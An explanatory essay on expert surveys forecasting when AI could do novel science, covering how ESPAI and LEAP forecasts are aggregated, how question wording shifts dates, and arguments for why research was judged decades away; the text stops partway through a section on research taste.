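# Expert forecasts of AI in novel science and complex social persuasion: why both were judged far off, and how the forecasts have fared

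## How researchers are asked when AI will manage a task

Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has asked published AI researchers when machines will be able to do particular tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. The respondents expected original research to be among the last. In 2023 their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics within 27 years, yet AI systems reached several of the research milestones within a few years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of progress with what various groups had expected and found that nearly all of them, including AI experts, had expected too little. Experts often named persuasion among the skills that would hold automation back, but they seldom said when AI would master it, so their judgement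 is much harder to check.

### The surveys

Most of the dated forecasts come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times. In 2016, she and her colleagues got replies from 352 authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The second survey ran from June to August 2022 and got 738 replies. For the third, in October 2023, they added four more publication venues, wrote to about 20,000 authors and got 2,778 replies. The fourth, in 2024, got 1,580 replies, and AI Impacts published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The response rate was about 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and somewhat higher in 2016.

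The questions hardly changed from round to round, so a shift in the answers should reflect a shift in opinion, or at least in who answered. But Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions for their 2019 survey, including the definition of human-level AI, and much of their data is not comparable with the rest, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

The figures below come from the 2023 round, the largest, unless another year is given. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), a 2025 journal article on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, gives forecast dates for 39 tasks. Each respondent saw four of these tasks, chosen at random, so each task received about 250 estimates.

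Respondents estimated when a task would become "feasible", meaning that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it ..." if it wanted to. They had to ignore whether any lab would want to. A task can therefore be feasible before any lab has built a system to do it, so a public demonstration shows only the latest date by which the task became feasible.

### From three answers to one date

For each milestone, a respondent's answer consists of three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents receive the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and fill in the number of years. The other half receive the years, usually 10, 20 and 50 from the date of the survey, and fill in the probabilities.

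Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, so Grace and colleagues fit a curve to them. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and climb towards 100%. One number sets the shape of the climb and another stretches it over time. For each respondent, they find the two numbers that minimize the sum Σ(pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)², where pᵢ is the probability in the respondent's i-th pair and p̂ᵢ is the height of the curve at the same year. The fitted curve gives a probability for every year, including years the survey didn't ask about. Because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, the method can't represent the view that a milestone may never come, and a respondent who holds that view is assigned a curve that climbs over a very long time.

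The researchers then take the mean of all the respondents' probabilities for each year, and these means make up the aggregate forecast. People usually quote the year in which it crosses 50%.

The effects of this averaging are easy to miss. Suppose two respondents have exponential curves, the simplest in the gamma family, and one gives a 50% chance within 10 years while the other gives a 50% chance within 50. Their probabilities after t years are 1 − 2^(−t/10) and 1 − 2^(−t/50).

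| Years from the survey | First respondent | Second respondent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 13% | 31% |
| 20 | 75% | 24% | 50% |
| 30 | 88% | 34% | 61% |
| 50 | 97% | 50% | 73% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 75% | 87% |

The average reaches 50% just after year 20, although the midpoint of the two respondents' own 50% dates, 10 and 50 years, is 30. By year 20 the first respondent is already at 75%, which offsets the second's lower probability. A headline date of "20 years" therefore describes neither respondent's view. The average takes about 116 years to reach 90%, because the first respondent eventually has almost no probability left to add and any further rise depends on the second.

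### How the wording moves the date

Whether people fill in years or probabilities ought to make no difference. In practice it makes a large one, and the clearest case is the survey's broadest question, on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition leaves out tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and it concerns what labs could build, whatever people then adopt. (For social work that exception may be a wide one. If a voter listens to a canvasser because a neighbour has come to the door, it is not obvious whether the task counts.)

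The aggregate forecast for HLMI reached 50% after 17 years among respondents who filled in years, but took 34 years among those who filled in probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers, which show the same effect without any fitted curves. The median answer was 20 years when respondents were asked how long it would take to reach even odds, but respondents asked how likely HLMI would be after 20 years gave a median of only 30%, and that group needed 40 years to get to 50%. The effect ran in the same direction in 2016 and 2022, and it also appears in the survey's other dated milestones. Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The published date for HLMI, 2047, therefore combines two sets of answers that differ by a factor of two.

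The gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for jobs is larger. AI Impacts asked 774 respondents about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The aggregate forecast gave full automation a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than HLMI, and the gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The forecasts differ this much even though the two events seem nearly the same, since jobs consist of tasks and machines that can do every task can presumably do the ones that make up a job.

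Grace and colleagues admit that they cannot explain the 69-year gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation, but the preprint of their paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) offers several possible reasons. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the HLMI question. The question about full automation came after a series on particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher), and thinking through a surgeon's work may make full automation seem further off. People may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may start considering what employers would adopt instead of what labs could build. More than one of these reasons is probably needed to explain the gap.

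The same survey series asked AI researchers to name an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. They most often named occupations in computing and mathematics (91 answers), which are similar to their own work, followed by the natural and social sciences (77). Healthcare, management and the arts were named less often.

The broad dates also change more between rounds than the narrow ones do. The 50% year for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, then became 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The dates for full automation in the three rounds were 2136, 2164 and 2116. Forecasts for the 32 single tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Grace and colleagues also estimated the arrival of human-level AI by asking respondents what fraction of the way to human performance their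 own area had come since they entered it, then extrapolating. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years of the HLMI forecast and far from the 93 of full automation. This is some reason to think the HLMI answers better reflect what respondents believed about the technology, though each person was judging only one area.

### How much the arithmetic matters

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to test how far the dates depend on the analysts' own choices. He first examined the gamma distributions fitted to each respondent's answers. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but will usually miss a third. Some of the misses are large. One respondent had put 90% on an event within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three points, the aggregate hardly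 changed. Most of the individual fits had been decent, and averaging seems to cancel out the errors in the rest.

The choice between a mean and a median matters more. Suppose a third respondent, who gives even odds at 200 years, joins the two in the table. The mean of the three curves crosses 50% after about 40 years. The median probability in each year follows the second respondent's curve, which crosses 50% after 50 years. The median curve starts below the mean (13% against 22% after 10 years) and ends above it (94% against 81% after 200). Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, full automation and all four occupations. He prefers the median, but rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". Averaging the years themselves does not give a useful result, because a few people write down enormous numbers. The mean answer for even odds of full automation was about 784,000 years.

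He also proposes merging the task and job questions into one estimate, which, with his other changes, gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He proposes this because the survey is quoted selectively. Of seven papers he found that cited either date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the earlier one, for HLMI. His complaint is fair, and anyone who quotes 2047 should probably also quote 2116. The merged figure is less persuasive, because if the two groups of respondents understood their questions to be about different things, a date halfway between their answers doesn't answer either question.

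Adamczewski shows that respondents disagreed widely. On his combined estimate for 2048, the middle half of respondents ranged from a 1% chance to a 60% chance. The narrow band around the published curves does not show this spread because it is a confidence interval for the average, which shrinks as more people reply, however much they disagree. On full automation by 2080 or 2100, respondents fell into two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty, and the average lay between them, where there were few respondents.

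### The people who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 never replied. If their views differ from those of the researchers who did, the survey's forecast dates are biased. Critics have mostly suspected that people who worry about an AI catastrophe are more likely to take part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises another possibility, that such surveys over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can do. Either group might expect powerful AI sooner than the average researcher does.

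Grace replied to the first suspicion in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology. Her team wrote to every author whose address it could find, offered payment, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the final page, so few can have quit after learning what the survey was about. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26% but suggested a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and a comparable recent survey of AI researchers had a rate of 4%. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, 5%, as everyone else.

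Much of this defends the answers about extinction, which the critics had targeted, and only partly applies to the dates. A low dropout rate is weak evidence about people who never opened the survey. The most useful comparison for the dates is by where researchers studied. Those who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average, and those who did reply expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others. A sample representative in this respect would have given a somewhat earlier date. Nobody has measured a bias in the other direction, though it may well exist. If enthusiasts did reply more often, the profession as a whole expected the research milestones even later than the published dates, and its error was larger than the error in those dates.

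Grace acknowledges that non-response bias is hard to rule out, and suggests paying some people far more than the usual $50 to see whether their answers differ. She also says individual predictions vary so much that most must be quite inaccurate, however good the average is.

### A panel that can be scored sooner

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has run a different kind of survey since June 2025, a monthly panel called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its design. The institute surveys experts (including computer scientists and economists), members of the public, and superforecasters, who have top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. Repeating the survey lets researchers track how opinions change, and some of the questions concern quantities that will soon be measured.

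In spring 2026, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute used a benchmark from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured in hours of human expert work. The survey asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave even odds of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Panelists also estimated how long the tasks would be by the end of 2026. All three groups' medians fell between 3 and 4 hours, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. These year-end estimates can be checked within months, whereas an ESPAI respondent's forecast of 2045 normally can't be checked for about two decades.

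The institute described a "rapid" scenario for 2030 and asked panelists what share of the panel would pick it, when the time came, as the closest match to reality. The average expert answered 23%, and the institute's report at first presented this as the probability of the scenario. It corrected the wording in November 2025, after an objection appeared in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. The two quantities are different because an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects about a quarter of the panel to misjudge it, gives the same answer as one who sees a one-in-four chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid".

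Most of the expert evidence on persuasion comes from researchers who read descriptions of occupations and rated each as automatable or not. A need for social skills counted against automation. These ratings do not include a year, so nobody can score them as early or late, as one can with an ESPAI date.

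## What counts as novel science, and the dates researchers gave

Researchers gave dates for research tasks but not for persuasion. In October 2023, the ESPAI respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least even odds of becoming feasible within ten years. Five of the six tasks they expected later were research: inferring the equations of a simulated world, replicating a machine-learning paper, writing one, proving publishable theorems, and solving a famous open problem in mathematics. The sixth was wiring a new house, which they expected in 17 years. The preprint mentions four exceptions but lists six, and Grace and colleagues corrected the count in the journal version.

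The respondents did not think that originality in general was far off. They gave AI at least even odds, within ten years, of writing fiction that makes the *New York Times* best-seller list, of producing new songs that listeners could not tell from Taylor Swift's, and of winning the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. The Putnam forecast is the most useful comparison with research mathematics, because the people who set contest problems have already solved them. Respondents gave 22 years for proving theorems good enough for a top journal, so they saw a gap of at least twelve years between solving hard problems that somebody had already solved and solving problems that nobody had.

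### Four kinds of scientific work

Novel science here means research that produces knowledge new to its field. In arguments about AI, the term covers several activities that require rather different abilities.

Replication means getting a known result again, by rerunning an experiment or rebuilding a program from its description. Solving a posed problem means answering a question that others have already stated and thought worth answering. Choosing a question means finding an unanswered one that a researcher can answer and whose answer will matter. Building a theory means introducing concepts that connect old results and let people ask questions they could not have asked before. Novel science in the strict sense begins with solving a posed problem, because a replication produces no new result, though it may show that an old one was wrong.

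These activities are listed roughly in order of increasing difficulty, but difficulty also varies a great deal within each one. Doctoral students often choose small questions of their own, yet hardly any of them could settle a famous conjecture that somebody else posed. The activities also overlap. Pierre de Fermat stated his last theorem in the seventeenth century, and Andrew Wiles had to develop a good deal of new theory to prove it in the 1990s. A forecaster who gives a very late date for solving a famous open problem may therefore be thinking of the theory it would require.

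Some cases are hard to classify. If a system proves an open conjecture using only methods that every specialist knows, the proof counts as solving a posed problem. It adds to what the field knows, and much published mathematics is of this sort, so a definition that excluded it would also exclude the work of many mathematicians. A new proof of an old theorem is harder to classify. Mathematicians proved the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers, in 1896. Half a century later, Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found a proof that avoided complex analysis. Their colleagues treated it as a major advance because many had doubted that such elementary tools could be enough. The proof added new knowledge of what it takes to prove the theorem. A tidier version of a textbook proof would not qualify because it would add no such knowledge.

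Other discoveries come from a search that people designed. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that the mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano began working on in January 2025 with two colleagues at the company. Google's language model, Gemini, writes Python programs that may run to hundreds of lines. A genetic algorithm then selects the programs that score well, varies them and repeats the process to search for an optimum. Such methods suit problems where the quality of an answer can be measured. Researchers had earlier used AI on one such problem, which is to place as many points as possible on a grid without any three of them forming an isosceles triangle.

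In a search like this, people choose the problem and decide how to score an answer. If the search finds a better arrangement than any previously known, that arrangement is new to the field, and it seems right to call it a solution to a problem that people posed.

This standard may be too broad. Volunteers' computers have been finding record-breaking prime numbers for decades by testing one candidate after another. Each of those primes is new to the field, but nobody regards the computers as scientists. People specified every step of the prime search beforehand, whereas in AlphaEvolve they specified the goal and the model wrote the programs. That is a difference of degree, and it is not obvious how much of the work a machine must do to deserve the credit. This matters less for checking the forecasts, because respondents estimated when a task would become feasible, not who should get the credit.

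### The five research tasks

The table lists the five tasks and their estimates from 2023. The third column, which we added to the survey data, gives our judgement of the kind of work each task mainly requires.

| Task | First asked | Kind of work | Years to even odds | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After exploring a simulation, "output the differential equations governing that world in symbolic form" | 2016 | Solving a posed problem whose answer is known | 12 | 2035 |
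| Replicate "a high-quality ML paper" | 2023 | Replication | 12 | 2035 |
| "Research and write" such a paper | 2023 | Choosing a question and answering it | 19 | 2042 |
| "Prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today" | 2016 | Solving a problem, often a self-chosen one | 22 | 2045 |
| Solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | Solving a posed problem, perhaps with new theory | 27 | 2050 |

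The figures in years come from the preprint by Grace and colleagues. The journal version is consistent with them. It lists the same number of exceptions to the ten-year rule, and its chart places the paper-writing, theorem and open-problem tasks among the milestones forecast to take longest.

The virtual-world task does not count as novel science by the definition above, because whoever built the simulation already knows the equations the system has to recover. It is still the only one of the five tasks that resembles the study of nature, since the system has to observe how things behave and work out a law from that. Respondents were therefore estimating when AI could carry out the process of discovery, without requiring the result to be new.

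The two tasks about machine-learning papers allow a cleaner comparison because they concern the same kind of product. Replicating a good paper takes reading, programming and a working experiment, and writing one also takes an idea worth testing. Respondents put seven years between the two tasks, which is the survey's closest measure of how much longer they expected originality to take. The measure is rough because mostly different people dated the two tasks, and "high-quality" may have meant different things in each.

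The gap between publishable theorems and a Millennium Prize problem is smaller, at five years. That is surprising compared with the record of human mathematicians, who publish theorems in top journals every month but had solved only one of the seven prize problems by the time of the survey. Respondents seem to have believed that once AI reached the ordinary professional level, it would soon surpass it.

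They also expected AI to manage these tasks at around the time it could do all human work. Respondents to the same survey gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence within 24 years. Their date for publishable theorems was two years earlier than that, and their date for the open problem was three years later. This order is logically consistent, because human workers can't solve the remaining prize problems on demand either, so a machine could outdo people at everything without being able to solve one. But most respondents expected the open problem to be solved at about the same time as human-level AI or later, not as a milestone on the way to it.

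Some of the wording is ambiguous. The word "today" in the theorem task sets the standard at 2023, which is sensible because journals might become more selective once machines can produce many theorems. But "high-quality" has no fixed standard, and one reviewer may accept a paper that another rejects. The last task refers to unsolved problems in the plural and mentions the Millennium Prize problems only as an example. Respondents might have pictured a system that solves one such problem, one that solves them regularly, or one that solves a conjecture that is merely old. Their forecasts could easily differ by years depending on which reading they chose.

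### How opinion moved between the rounds

Only the virtual-world and theorem tasks go back to 2016. The other three were among seven that AI Impacts added in 2023, so they have no earlier forecasts to compare with.

Among tasks in general, Grace and colleagues could compare 18 with the 2016 round, and respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 of them. Dates can move later even while people feel they are making progress, because the expected wait can still get shorter. Someone who said "twelve years" in 2016 meant 2028, but if the same person said "ten years" in 2023, they meant 2033.

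Broader expectations also changed little for years. *Forecasting AI Progress*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports a late-2019 survey in which researchers gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The survey's definition, which covered "every or almost every task" that people can currently do, is somewhat looser than AI Impacts' definition, but the date is within a year of those from 2016 and 2022. The large shift came only in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

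AI Impacts also asked when the occupation of "AI researcher" would become fully automatable. Respondents in 2023 expected this about 25 years earlier than respondents had the year before. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for AI researchers moved earlier, while the dates for the other three occupations in the survey (surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople) moved later.

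It is not clear why the forecast for the job moved so much when forecasts for single tasks moved by about a year on average. The reason may be partly arithmetical, since a date many decades away has more room to move earlier, and a modest change in how fast people think the field is progressing shifts a distant date more than a near one. But this was also the occupation respondents knew best. By October 2023 many of them had presumably used language models to write code, whereas few are likely to have learned anything new about surgery.

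The write-in question on the last jobs to be automated fits this picture only loosely. Scientific occupations came second to computing and mathematics, with 77 answers against 56 for healthcare, 49 for management and 39 for the arts. These numbers are too small to support the claim, which people sometimes make, that the profession expects science to be automated last. The block containing the question went to 774 respondents, so about one in ten named a scientific occupation. Answers were widely scattered, and the two leading categories together account for little more than a fifth. Respondents had also seen "AI researcher" in the same block, which may have made them think of their own kind of work.

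### Three forecasts of a Millennium Prize problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for solving each. They are convenient for forecasters because everybody agrees on the list, and a solution would be hard to miss. At least three groups have been asked differently worded questions about them.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Answer |
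|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | A leading lab could build, within a year, a system that solves long-standing problems such as these | 50% by 2050 |
| LEAP, 2025 | AI systems "solve or substantially assist in solving" one | 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus, opened 2024 | An AI system "operating independently" settles one, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the result | 50% by December 2035 |

The LEAP figure is the median expert's probability in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. At first sight, experts seem to have become much more optimistic in two years. The 2023 forecast reached 50% after 27 years, and a simple exponential curve through that point gives 1 − 2^(−17/27), or about 35%, by 2040. This is only a rough guide because the real aggregate curve has a different shape, but a rise from 35% to 60% would be large.

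Some of that rise must come from the wording. The LEAP question counts cases where AI substantially assists as well as cases where it solves the problem, so a consistent forecaster has to give it at least as high a probability as a question about solving alone. How much higher depends on what "substantially" means. A mathematician might have an AI system prove a crucial lemma, search the literature for a forgotten technique, or run calculations that rule out a false lead, and reasonable judges could disagree about whether the last two count. By 2040 it would be odd if anyone solved a prize problem without using AI for something. An expert who thought so could reach 60% mainly because they expected mathematicians to solve such a problem by then.

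However, ESPAI respondents judged what a lab could do if it chose to, while LEAP's experts judged what would actually happen. That difference should make the LEAP probability lower, though a lab would probably not wait long to try for prizes this famous.

Across all the panel's questions, roughly half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from the uncertainty each expert expressed. If the prize question followed that pattern, experts' opinions varied widely around the median of 60%.

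The question on the forecasting site Metaculus is the strictest of the three and got the earliest date. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the system to work independently and the result to be published in a journal, which could take a year or more after the proof. A proof that the problem is undecidable would also count. The median forecast was the end of 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030 and 7.3% after 2070. Only 17 people had contributed, and they had chosen to answer the question, so this is weak evidence about what informed people in general expected. It does suggest that who answers, and when, can matter more than how demanding the question is, because if wording were the main influence, the three dates would run in roughly the opposite order.

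### What the surveys left out

None of the five ESPAI tasks separates choosing a question from answering it. Writing a machine-learning paper involves both, and proving a publishable theorem usually does too, since mathematicians mostly choose their own problems. A respondent who thought AI would soon be good at answering questions but poor at choosing them therefore had no way to express that. The occupation of AI researcher comes closest to capturing the choice of question, because a machine that took over the entire job would have to decide what to work on. But that occupation covers only one field and includes everything else researchers do.

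The research tasks concern mathematics, machine learning and a simulated world. None involves laboratory science, and none asks for a new theory, though solving a famous open problem might require one. No respondent had to say when AI might find a drug target or discover a new material, so the 2023 dates are a limited guide to progress in "science" as most people use the word.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey, found that 39% of American adults and 91% of staff at Anthropic, the AI company that ran the survey, expect AI to be able to make a "Nobel-level discovery" by 2030. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities, and neither group is a sample of scientists. That very broad phrase also combines activities that this section separates. A Nobel-level discovery may not require a new question, since half of the 2024 chemistry prize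 went to two developers of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which was a problem biologists had posed decades before.

Choosing a research question also has parts, and scientists already use AI differently for them. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used a ChatGPT plan for researchers. When exploring a general direction, these scientists often asked the model to propose what to investigate. When working out a specific research question, they typically supplied the question or idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. Two of the three researchers work at OpenAI and the third is its paid contractor. The users had all signed up for the plan, so scientists elsewhere may behave differently. The messages show what the scientists asked for, but not whether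 the model's proposals were any good.

The surveys may have this gap partly because such milestones are hard to define. Anyone competent can check a proof, and a journal either accepts a paper or does not, but people can tell whether a question was worth asking only after others have worked on it. A survey could perhaps ask when AI will propose a question that several independent groups take up within five years. Even five years might be too short for theories. Bernhard Riemann presented his geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and it became indispensable to physics only when Einstein completed his theory of gravity in 1915.

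## The arguments that novel science was decades away

The answers to the ESPAI milestone questions contain dates and almost no reasons. A respondent who wrote 2050 for solving a famous open problem may have believed that machines lack imagination, or that they make too many mistakes to finish a long proof, and we can't tell which from the date.

The best record of the reasoning comes from LEAP, whose panelists explain their forecasts in writing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts and 58 superforecasters about AI in science in August and September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to, by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. The median for 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said about 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more. The institute compared the reasons behind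 the low and high forecasts. It quotes panelists anonymously and rarely counts how many gave a particular reason, so the rationales are better evidence of what the arguments were than of how common they were. Panelists also wrote them two years after the main ESPAI round, so applying them to the 2023 respondents involves some guesswork.

Several reasons for low forecasts had little to do with AI. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and mathematicians had made slow progress on the seven problems. One panelist set 60% as "some hard limit" on the chance that anyone could settle any of them. These are sensible reasons for caution about that question, but they don't apply to research in general. The five arguments below apply more broadly because they concern what AI systems can do.

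### Models recombine what they were trained on

Many panelists with low forecasts concluded that language models can rearrange what is in the human-written text they learn from, but that a major discovery needs a concept that isn't there. One wrote that if the prize problems need "new insights absent from the training data", language models are not up to the task. This panelist wanted AI that could produce "non-combinatorial insights", meaning ideas that don't come from recombining learned patterns. A mathematician on the panel said that models could get new results by applying known techniques, but that those results would be "very easy for top working mathematicians".

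The mathematician conceded a good deal, because new results reached by known techniques still count as novel science. The argument therefore supports a late date for solving a prize problem much better than a late date for proving publishable theorems. ESPAI respondents expected the theorems only five years before the prize problem.

Panelists with high forecasts responded by citing recent results. AI systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and scores were rising on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student several days. One panelist had also raised their forecast after an OpenAI researcher announced in August 2025 that GPT-5 had produced new mathematics. The sceptics replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a prize problem can take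 up whole careers, and that models still solved fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. Both sides could accept these facts and still disagree about whether proving a famous conjecture is a harder version of solving a contest problem or a different kind of task.

The rationales include no way to recognise a non-combinatorial insight. Einstein built his theory of gravity out of Riemann's geometry and the old observation that all bodies fall alike, which could be called a recombination. If so, machines need only recombine well, and the argument sets no obvious limit on them. Otherwise, sceptics need to explain what Einstein added. The most likely answer is that he saw which ideas were worth combining, which would make this an argument about taste.

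Some later evidence favours the sceptics. Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) built PreScience, a collection of about 98,000 recent AI papers for testing whether models can forecast research. When Ai2, the institute behind the project, used models to simulate twelve months of AI research, the simulated papers were less diverse and less novel than the ones people wrote. The weakness came from generating the new work, not from choosing the teams or the earlier papers to build on. However, a model asked for a plausible next paper will tend to produce a typical one, and the average novelty of its output is weak evidence of how novel the best of a thousand attempts would be.

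### Errors compound over a long task

A research project can involve hundreds of steps, and one early mistake may spoil everything that follows. LEAP panelists who expected slow progress called reliability "a difficult bar to clear". One pointed to driverless cars, which had taken more than 15 years and over $100 billion without becoming universal, to show how hard it is to get a machine to complete a whole task.

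If a task has n independent steps, each succeeds with probability p, and all must succeed, then the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A system that is 99% reliable at each step would therefore finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and would almost never finish a 1,000-step task.

But researchers check their work. Suppose a system checks each step, catches a share c of the errors, never rejects a correct step, and repeats any step in which it catches an error. If the error rate is e, the chance that a step ends in an unnoticed error falls from e to e(1 − c)/(1 − ec). If e is 1% and c is 90%, that chance is about 0.1%.

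| Steps in the task | No checks | Checks catch 90% of errors | Checks catch 99% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36% | 90% |

The extra work is small, since the system repeats only about one step in a hundred. Checking the finished product also helps. If a system has a 37% chance of success and somebody can reliably tell a good result from a bad one, five independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success.

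Under the formula, a system that makes a tenth as many errors can also manage a task about ten times as long at the same overall success rate. Panelists who expected rapid progress cited METR's measurements and inferred from them that the length of software task a model can complete was growing four- to tenfold a year.

In May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 3 hours and 6 minutes. If its errors compounded at a constant rate, it would complete a 40-hour task about 6% of the time (0.8^(40/3.1)), and many research projects take far longer than a working week. But if the 80% task length grew fourfold a year, the low end of the panelists' range, it would pass 40 hours in less than two years. On these assumptions, compounding errors are a reason to expect a delay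 of years, and would justify expecting a delay of decades only if reliability stopped improving.

Some panelists believed something close to that, because they doubted that models could notice their own mistakes. Repeated attempts don't help when the errors have a common cause. A model that misunderstands a definition, for example, will probably misunderstand it on all five attempts. The institute asked panelists what share of the expert panel would, at the end of 2030, consider each of seven weaknesses serious. The median expert's answer was 20% for poor long-term memory and 55% for poor metacognition and continual learning, the highest of the seven. That category includes noticing one's own errors, knowing when to ask for help and acquiring new skills after training. According to one rationale, models "don't know what they don't know". How far errors compound therefore depends largely on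 whether something outside the model can show that it has gone wrong.

### Most science lacks fast, reliable feedback

Developers have improved models' reasoning largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. This works well when scoring is quick, cheap and accurate.

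In much of science, testing an idea is slow and early results can mislead. One LEAP panelist noted that a new drug typically takes more than ten years to get through the American approval process. Several panelists said that the first drugs discovered with AI did unusually well in Phase I trials, which mainly test safety, but were only average in Phase II, where researchers begin to test whether a drug works. The median expert expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in 5% of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters usually expected less from AI than the experts did, but here they forecast 45% for 2040.

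Panelists with high forecasts made an exception for mathematics. It can be written as text, which suits language models, and its answers are "typically verifiable allowing for easy rewards", as one panelist put it. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, without a laboratory or a referee, so an AI system can make a great many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This also stops errors from compounding, because a proof with a faulty step fails the check. One panelist who doubted that AI would soon reason well about the "messy open world" still expected superhuman performance in mathematics and programming.

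Other panelists thought the exception too generous. One wrote that reinforcement learning needs a supply of suitable problems with a way to score them, and that nobody had yet managed this beyond the level of human experts. For a famous conjecture, a proof checker rewards only a complete proof, so a model with a one-in-a-billion chance of finding one would score zero on almost every attempt and learn nothing from those failures. Researchers can get around this by starting with easier problems or by splitting the conjecture into smaller claims, but then someone has to choose claims that lead towards the proof. Another panelist complained that there was too little good mathematical writing to train on, since published proofs seldom record how their authors thought.

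Outside mathematics, the main objection was that laboratories could speed up the feedback. One panelist with a high forecast for drug discovery imagined automated laboratories that design, make and test compounds, then use the results to design the next batch. That would shorten some feedback loops, but clinical trials would still be slow. A stronger objection is that human scientists make discoveries with the same slow, noisy feedback, so slow feedback is an obstacle to AI in particular only if machines need much more feedback than people do. That was reasonable to believe in 2025, but it could stop being true as training methods change.

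The order of the ESPAI dates suggests that the 2023 respondents did not give much weight to feedback. By the reasoning of LEAP's optimists, mathematics should have come early, because a computer can easily check a proof. Instead, the ESPAI respondents expected AI to write a good machine-learning paper before it proved publishable theorems, and to solve a famous open problem later still. Either they gave little thought to proof checking, or they considered mathematics so hard that easy checking would not make up for it.

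### Taste cannot be trained from examples

Scientists often say the hardest part of research is knowing which problems matter. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, mostly from AI companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder for AI. Some called the missing ability creativity, and others "research taste".

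A doctoral student among them gave the fullest version of the argument. The student said that most research ideas are mediocre, a few are very valuable, and experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. Machine-learning models, on this view, tend to learn what is typical in their data, whereas taste means recognising the exception.

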